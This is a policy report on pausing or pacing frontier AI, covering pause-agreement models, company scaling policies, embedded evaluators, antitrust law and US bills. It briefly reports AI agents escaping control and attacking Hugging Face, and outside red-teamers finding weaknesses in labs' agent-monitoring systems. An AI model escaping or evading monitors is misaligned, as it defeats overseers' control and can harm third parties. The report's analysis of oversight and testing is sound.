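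China would have particular reason to hesitate. In the plan, China has 20% of the world's computing power by 2040 and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps chips in storage, safe from attack. The United States owns 80% of those and China owns 8%. If both sides carried out their threats, China would fall from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth.

Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked whether it was real.

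### How a pause runs out of time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much time each country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed development. This response window runs from the rival's breakout to the moment when its gain becomes decisive. The paper's main example of an agreement is Plan A.

A country that is behind advances in two ways. Its own research closes a certain amount of the gap each month, and learning from the leader closes a share of whatever gap remains. In a simplified version, with research at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

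ln(1 + u) ÷ c

where c is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is how much faster it advances that way at first than through its own research.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and c is 13.2%. The follower then takes 12 months to catch up. Its starting pace of 16.6 points a month would close the gap in six months, but it slows down because it has less to learn as it gets closer. It advances 10 points a month when half the gap is closed, and 3.4 at the end.

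If both countries pause and keep their promises, the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Even with diminishing returns, computing power that doubles every six months would let a secret programme do its own research four times as fast after two years as at the start. In Gan's full model, the time to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74, even though neither country has cheated or improved its AI.

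A shorter window requires inspectors to find a breach sooner. Gan calculates what governments would pay for earlier detection by assigning each country the following payoffs.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| A country advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 for the cheater, 0.6 for the other |
| Both countries race | 1.0 each |

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%, because its average payoff is then no more than the 2.5 it would get by cooperating. To reach 32%, inspectors must find a breach at an average rate of 0.383 ÷ w per month, where w is the response window in months. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 times that rate. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country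 will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than bear the cost.

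A 32% chance of detection would deter a government only if it weighs the odds as Gan assumes. A government that broke out anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Raising the chance of detection to 95% would require 0.25 findings a month even at the start, about four and a half times the rate the countries would pay for.

### Which assumptions drive the result

Gan had no evidence from which to estimate the payoffs and the monitoring cost and chose illustrative values, so the date of month 18.9 is not a forecast. How far the date moves when the inputs change is more useful.

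| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| AI takes 36 months, not 18, to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing top experts | 19.1 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race, not half | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
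| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer. Gan supposes that it cuts the risk of a catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Both countries then have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay more for inspections. With cheaper monitoring, the limit is 31.8 months because Gan's example pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

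Equal computing power makes an agreement much harder because the follower then advances through its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. At the start, the follower would need 4.4 months to catch up, already less than the 6.89 months required for an agreement to work. Halving the monitoring cost would make an agreement possible even with equal computing power.

The payoffs matter just as much, and they are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. The scenario behind Gan's model implies 80%. If governments believed the higher figure, the leader would at first rather tolerate a breakout than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. The agreement could hold only from month 6.1, after safety research had made a race less deadly, to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe were 28%, the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement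 would fail almost immediately.

Gan also counts a follower as the winner once it passes the paused leader. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for the full three years. The follower gets ahead, but the leader restarts and still reaches the top-expert level first. A breakout is decisive in this example only if a temporary lead is worth having, perhaps because a country could use it to attack.

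The benefits of waiting also depend on what happens after the race. If the first country to finish removes the danger from both countries' AI, a two-year joint pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe, compared with 80% in a race. If the other country continues and may still cause a disaster, the chance is 79% with the pause and 99% in a race.

### What five years would require

Plan A calls for a 60-month pause, three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example can hold. It also begins at a more dangerous point. Gan's pause starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, while Plan A's starts when AI surpasses top experts. In Gan's model, AI at that level makes research ten times as fast with the same computing power. In the AI Futures Project's own default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI reaches that level. If the response window were two months,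 an agreement could begin only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

By 2035, Plan A would also have brought the two rivals closer in capability, since open publication lets China catch up. This protects the world from a monopoly but shortens the warning time, which Gan measures, for two equal countries, as the time a secret programme needs to build a decisive lead. If that time is six months at the start, the agreement never works at the original monitoring cost. If it is 12 months, Gan's formula gives the following dates for different rates of growth in computing power.

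| Computing power doubles every | Last month, at Gan's monitoring cost | Last month, at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (Gan's assumption) | 12 | 26 |
| 1 year | 22 | 48 |
| 18 months | 31 | 69 |
| 3 years | 60 | 134 |

At Gan's rate, computing power would grow about 1,000-fold in five years. Under Plan A, it would grow much more slowly from 2034, doubling every one to three years. Only the slowest of those rates gives the full 60 months without cheaper monitoring. The pause therefore has to include a strict limit on new chips. That limit would also have to start well before 2035, because the chips that countries add in the early 2030s would already have shortened the window by the time the pause began.

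Davidson would go further and start by banning new data centres and chip factories, while letting software improve slowly. Governments could add hardware later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres that had become valuable. Someone who worked on Plan A for months suggested a similar variant in the comments on the announcement and guessed that tight limits on computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

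Both variants have drawbacks. Limiting chips first would leave safety researchers with less computing power, and developers might turn to new designs whose reasoning is harder to read than that of a large present-day model. Hidden chips would also matter more if the legal projects were smaller. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger and both the inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable. Given Davidson's doubts about that threat, the case for limiting chips first looks stronger.

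A harsher punishment could in principle lengthen the pause. If a cheater who was caught ended up with nothing, instead of the 1.0 from an ordinary race, the critical window in Gan's main example would fall from 6.89 months to 4.4, and the agreement could hold until about month 30. But if destroying the data centres also left the other country with nothing, that country would do better to race and take the 1.0, so Davidson's objection applies to Gan's example too.

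Cheaper monitoring looks more promising. Kokotajlo says that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Continuous audits might find a breach in days, whereas Gan's agreement initially needs a rate of only about one finding every 31 months. If those estimates are right, the cost of monitoring is unlikely to end the pause. But Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman found that the risk of exposing secrets has often prevented arms control, and it might lead a government to refuse even very cheap inspections.

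Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart. Faster detection would suit Plan A, since its inspectors could improve their tools during the early 2030s. An earlier restart would conflict with the plan's purpose, because Kokotajlo wants the pause to last until researchers have solved alignment. The harder alignment proves, the longer the two countries would have to hold back while the window for detection shrank.

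## AI companies: from promises to stop to requests for a shared slowdown

Gan's model concerns an agreement between governments, but the companies that build frontier AI could restrain themselves without a treaty. Since 2018, several of them have promised to stop in certain circumstances. They then added exceptions that would apply if their rivals continued, and in 2026 some asked governments to make a shared slowdown possible.

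### Promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might leave no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

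OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, which is close to the timing in the charter, but the two companies still compete. OpenAI can reasonably answer that Anthropic is not about to get there first. The clause would be most useful in a close race, but it is least likely to apply then because no company is clearly losing.

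In 2023 companies began to tie their promises to the abilities of their own models. Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy" that September, and METR, then called ARC Evals, recommended the approach a week later. Anthropic's policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, and each level required certain security measures and safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models improved faster than it could prepare the safeguards. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 ruled out further work on any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they would set themselves.

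These policies let a company commit to caution without giving anything up immediately. But the companies wrote the limits, ran most of the tests and could change the policies. In Han's models, pledges made a race safer because somebody slowed down the teams that broke their pledges, a power that nobody had over AI companies.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first exceptions concerned rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, saying it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment.

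In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to publish regular risk reports and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

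Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its other reasons were that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the strongest security measures were probably beyond any single company, and that governments had not turned voluntary policies into law as it had hoped.

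Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so the argument about rivals was a reason not to make the promise at all. The problem with the tests is more serious, because a threshold cannot trigger a pause if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. The new condition fits Carlsmith's idea of "burning a lead", but it means that a company in second place has promised very little and that no company has to stop when two are level.

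### Pausing as a group

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a way around this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
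5. The developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Because everyone pauses, the company that finds the danger does not lose its place to a rival, which removes a reason to avoid looking for dangers. A company that is behind might welcome a pause more or less than the leader would, depending on what work the pause covers.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, all hire the same auditor and pause when it finds a problem, or follow a law that requires them to pause. The voluntary version could start soonest but gives companies the least reason to trust one another. An agreement or a shared auditor would bind them more firmly but might violate competition law. A legal requirement would largely remove that legal risk, but a legislature would have to pass it.

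### Asking for the option to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement and said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but it did not propose doing so yet. In a policy framework from the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for laws requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators.

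*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July, took the same approach. It asked for the tools to slow down automated AI research but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Signatories rose from 1,171 to 1,224 within about a day and later passed 1,300. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count by company, based on LinkedIn estimates of staff numbers. By that count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's, 2% of Google DeepMind's and almost none of those at Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

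The signatories were a small share of each company but held many of the top jobs. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Dean Ball, who had criticised the *Statement on Superintelligence* for not explaining how a moratorium would work, had joined OpenAI by then and also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought failing to plan for one "would be negligent".

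Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was far too mild. He argued that engineers who disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing would close it, and would not begin by praising its potential benefits to commuters. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz accepted that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", because it let people with different fears sign the same request. The statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but it cannot show how many of them would support using that option, or when.

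### Amodei's plan and the first replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted to slow down because AI development had accelerated since the summer and because OpenAI's agents had escaped in July. Their targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he wanted every frontier company to respond as if the July incident had been its own.

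The essay proposes three steps, the first of which, embedded evaluators, is supposed to make the other two possible. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compared them with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The second step would set common safety standards among companies in democracies and limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third step would be global, but would go only as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei did not say how much slower progress should be.

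Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment to evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk also responded favourably. Demis Hassabis had said in January that he was open to a conditional pause. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI then called for US-led international technical standards.

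This was remarkable agreement among companies that had ignored the 2023 request for a pause. But admitting evaluators only lets outsiders see how fast a company is developing AI, and does not slow that development.

### Evaluators with a desk and a laptop

Outsiders had already done some testing inside AI companies. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research reported that a similar three-week test at OpenAI had also found weaknesses.

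Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team now had employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early talks with Hugging Face.

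METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can remove nonpublic information. METR can then disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also thinks it has too few people. Anthropic could, as he points out, withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

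Anthropic's size illustrates the complaint about numbers. It had about 5,600 employees on LinkedIn in July, or more than 900 for each of the six evaluators. The record on independence is better than Gyges expected in September. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment that autumn, apart from free use of its models, and publicly disagreed with the company on an important point. The largest gap is in authority, because METR can tell the public that Anthropic is moving too fast but cannot order it to stop.

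### How much faster AI is advancing

METR's disagreement concerned Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which covered the company's models up to 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that those models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

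METR's main assessment tried to measure the acceleration. Between August and October, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They relied mostly on an index that combines the results of many capability tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

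METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If AI assistance accounted for 80% of it, as METR tentatively estimated, progress without that assistance would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

These figures call for caution because the tests mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and because the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The lower estimate could mean that earlier tests understated Anthropic's models, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A new technique like this can cause a temporary burst of progress. METR also thought that other factors mattered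 more than AI assistance in late 2025.

The outlook may matter more to the debate about pacing than the exact figure. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted information that it said could speed up other AI developers. The redactions are a sensible precaution if the race is dangerous, but a company protecting its lead would also make them.

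### The November essay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also proposes five principles for an American law.

| Principle | What it would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
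| Risk assessment | Companies assess the dangers of the models they sell | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models | Has outside groups test some models |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access judge safety practices | Hosts a team from METR |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait before they use a new frontier model to build better ones | Waits 14 days |
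| Pacing | The government blocks the training or use of models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

The last principle resembles the promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in February 2026, except that a law would bind every company. That difference is at least consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the promise.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they followed the law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points. Amodei would combine these rules with tight controls on chip exports to keep China behind.

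The speed limit is the newest idea. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. During that time, it will not use the new model for research that makes future models more capable.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the slowdown Amodei is willing to make hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström would stop the car. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but now puts Amodei's preferred speed at 85.

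Häggström supposes that the crucial period of self-improvement takes six generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because the previous model could keep doing research during each wait. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would delay progress by only seven days, or six weeks over six generations, while the legal version would delay it by six to nine months in total. Amodei himself thinks researchers need an extra year or two.

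The limit would have more effect if AI improved very suddenly. If a new model made research ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would delay progress by 54 days. A wait also gives evaluators a chance to examine a model before it helps design its successor. Fourteen days is very little time for that, because METR's staff needed three weeks to test a monitoring system and eleven weeks to assess the acceleration.

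### Has anyone slowed down?

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees have moved from making models more capable to working on safety. They will try to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

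Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If China lags by three months, as Raschka estimates, a leader that waits six weeks could lose nearly half of its advantage. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay does not cover the rest of Anthropic's research and development. Its researchers can keep improving existing models and looking for better algorithms, and some of their findings may speed up the postponed run.

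Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

OpenAI stopped some training after the July incident, then resumed. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November. Two companies have slowed specific projects for a few weeks, and one has let in outsiders who can describe its work. The industry has not slowed down overall, and METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic was speeding up until at least October.

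### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that companies that want to slow down are free to do so now. Anthropic's delay shows that he is partly right, since a company that leads by a few months can spend some of that time on safety without anyone's permission. But Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that no single developer was willing to stop alone, and Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy in February support his claim. Sacks's argument holds for a delay of weeks, but a company that slowed down alone for the year or two that Amodei wants would probably fall behind.

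Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and particularly to letting Amodei set the terms. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, with a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. Even a sincere leader in that position may struggle to tell necessary limits from merely convenient ones.

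Some people inside the companies share that view. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should determine the pace of progress, and that the public first needs to know far more about what companies are training and using internally. The November essay's call for a law only partly answers Karpf, because the leading company wrote the first outline of that law.

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports a charge very similar to one Andrew Ng made in 2023, that the companies' proposals are partly meant to protect their position against smaller rivals. Export controls would also hold back Chinese competitors that give their models away.

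Some parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-interest. A speed limit on self-improvement would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, and Anthropic does not obviously benefit from leaving states free to pass stricter laws. Legislators could test the companies' intentions by applying the burdensome rules only to the largest developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI still supported the bill, the charge of regulatory capture would be much weaker.

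Mowshowitz instead criticises Anthropic for speeding up the field when, he thinks, its standards are still far too low to justify doing so. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluators suggests that this can work. But Amodei admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks a company in second place can also set an example.

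### What competitors may agree on

A joint slowdown may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. It covers agreements to hold back a product as well as agreements on price. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

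Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as protecting public safety. The court held that nobody could justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

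In broad terms, the risks under American law are as follows.

| What AI companies might do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to slow down, even after seeing a rival do so | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Ask the government together for a law | Low, because the law protects joint lobbying |
| Share information about attacks and dangerous behaviour in models | Usually low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
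| Do safety research or write technical standards together | Moderate; courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition |
| Agree to delay training or releases | High |
| Obey the same speed limit because a law requires it | Low |

In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would protect companies that share information about threats, but it would not clearly cover an agreement about the speed of AI development. Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption.

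Four days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the subscribers treat Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and it does not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

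The suit has an obvious weakness, because the subscribers would have to show that they received a worse product, and Altman promised to admit evaluators, not to improve ChatGPT more slowly. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed will not help them. The talks Lehane described could be more damaging, depending on what the companies discussed.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. In a stag hunt, companies need to tell one another clearly that they will hold back if the others do. The clearer and more public those statements are, the more they look like an agreement that a court could punish.

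In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argue that the companies could hold properly structured safety talks without one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such advice would help with joint research or warnings about dangerous models, but it would not stop private customers from suing.

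Guidance would probably be enough for the first three steps of Alaga and Schuett's scheme if each company decided for itself whether to pause after hearing of a danger. A binding promise to pause together would be much riskier without legislation. A law that imposed the same limits on each company would avoid that risk, because the companies would not need to agree with one another. Amodei relies on such a law far more in his second essay than in his first.

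## What governments have done

By early December 2026, no major government had passed a law limiting the pace of AI development. They had mostly proposed bills and collected voluntary promises. The United States had also restricted chip exports, which slows a rival rather than its own companies.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the dangers together but did not commit to stopping any kind of development.

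At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to hold back models that exceeded risk limits the companies set themselves. In a separate statement, which China did not sign, 27 countries and the EU said they would define what level of risk from a model counts as severe.

The governments had not agreed on any such thresholds when they met again in Paris in February 2025. France called the event the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Nothing that governments or companies signed at these summits was legally binding.

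### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the strictest American bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has not become law. The summary of its main clauses below draws on Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call.

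| Clause | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Superintelligence is AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Prohibition | Nobody may build or deploy superintelligence, permanently |
| "Precursor" traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence |
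| Pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations stops at once, until a new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | A new federal department writes the safety rules, with advice from a scientific and technical board |
| After the pause | Companies need a charter from the department, file plans before development and get approval before public release |
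| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations |
| Other countries | The department works with the State Department to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence |

The sponsors narrowed their definition before they introduced the bill. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models might arguably have met that test. They have a better chance of falling outside the bill's definition, which requires a system to beat people at most tasks.

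A developer might still be able to train a strong model during the pause within the limit of 10²⁵ operations, provided the model had none of the precursor traits. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice that many operations to train. But if algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since its release, a run of 10²⁵ operations in September 2026 would achieve more than 20 times as much as GPT-4's training did.

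The condition for ending the pause is also odd, because it depends on hiring staff and writing rules rather than on progress in safety research. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

### Would it outlaw today's AI?

The listed traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, get around restrictions to hack computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of these traits. By that description, the bill would ban systems that leading companies already have.

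This criticism is convincing. The deception criterion alone could cover most chatbots, since a model that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive. Because the bill forbids possession, it could also apply to someone who had downloaded an open model with one of the traits. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from AI. Supporters could reasonably argue that models able to hack other people's computers should be illegal. But banning those models would ban much of today's frontier AI, and lawmakers should debate the bill with that in mind.

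Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 pause letter, opposed the bill on the day the sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause of several years may be necessary and wants a federal AI agency. He objects to a permanent ban in the United States alone because he thinks it would guarantee that the country fell behind. He also thinks the bill reflects a naive view of how hard it is to measure AI abilities and focuses too much on hypothetical dangers.

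Marcus prefers a rule suggested by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers keep building narrow tools and systems well below the frontier, but they could build more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. This would give companies a reason to invest in safety, since success would let them proceed. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* also set conditions for lifting its prohibition. The Sanders–Casar bill would keep superintelligence illegal unless Congress changed the law, even if there were a proven method of controlling it.

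Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026, according to Fortune, and President Trump could veto it if a later Congress passed it.

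In November Casar proposed starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. Such a bill would be easier to pass but just as hard to write, because it would need a test that a company could apply before it broke the rule. The original bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and its estimate still had a wide margin of error.

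### Stopping the buildings instead

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would forbid new construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and has not become law.

The sponsors present the moratorium partly as a pause on AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites the 2023 letter and notes that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had both supported slowing down if other countries did the same, a condition the bill does not include. Its supporters also want more than safety from superintelligence. The findings listed in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) include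 Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Congress might take a very long time if it had to settle the future of work before anyone could build data centers again.

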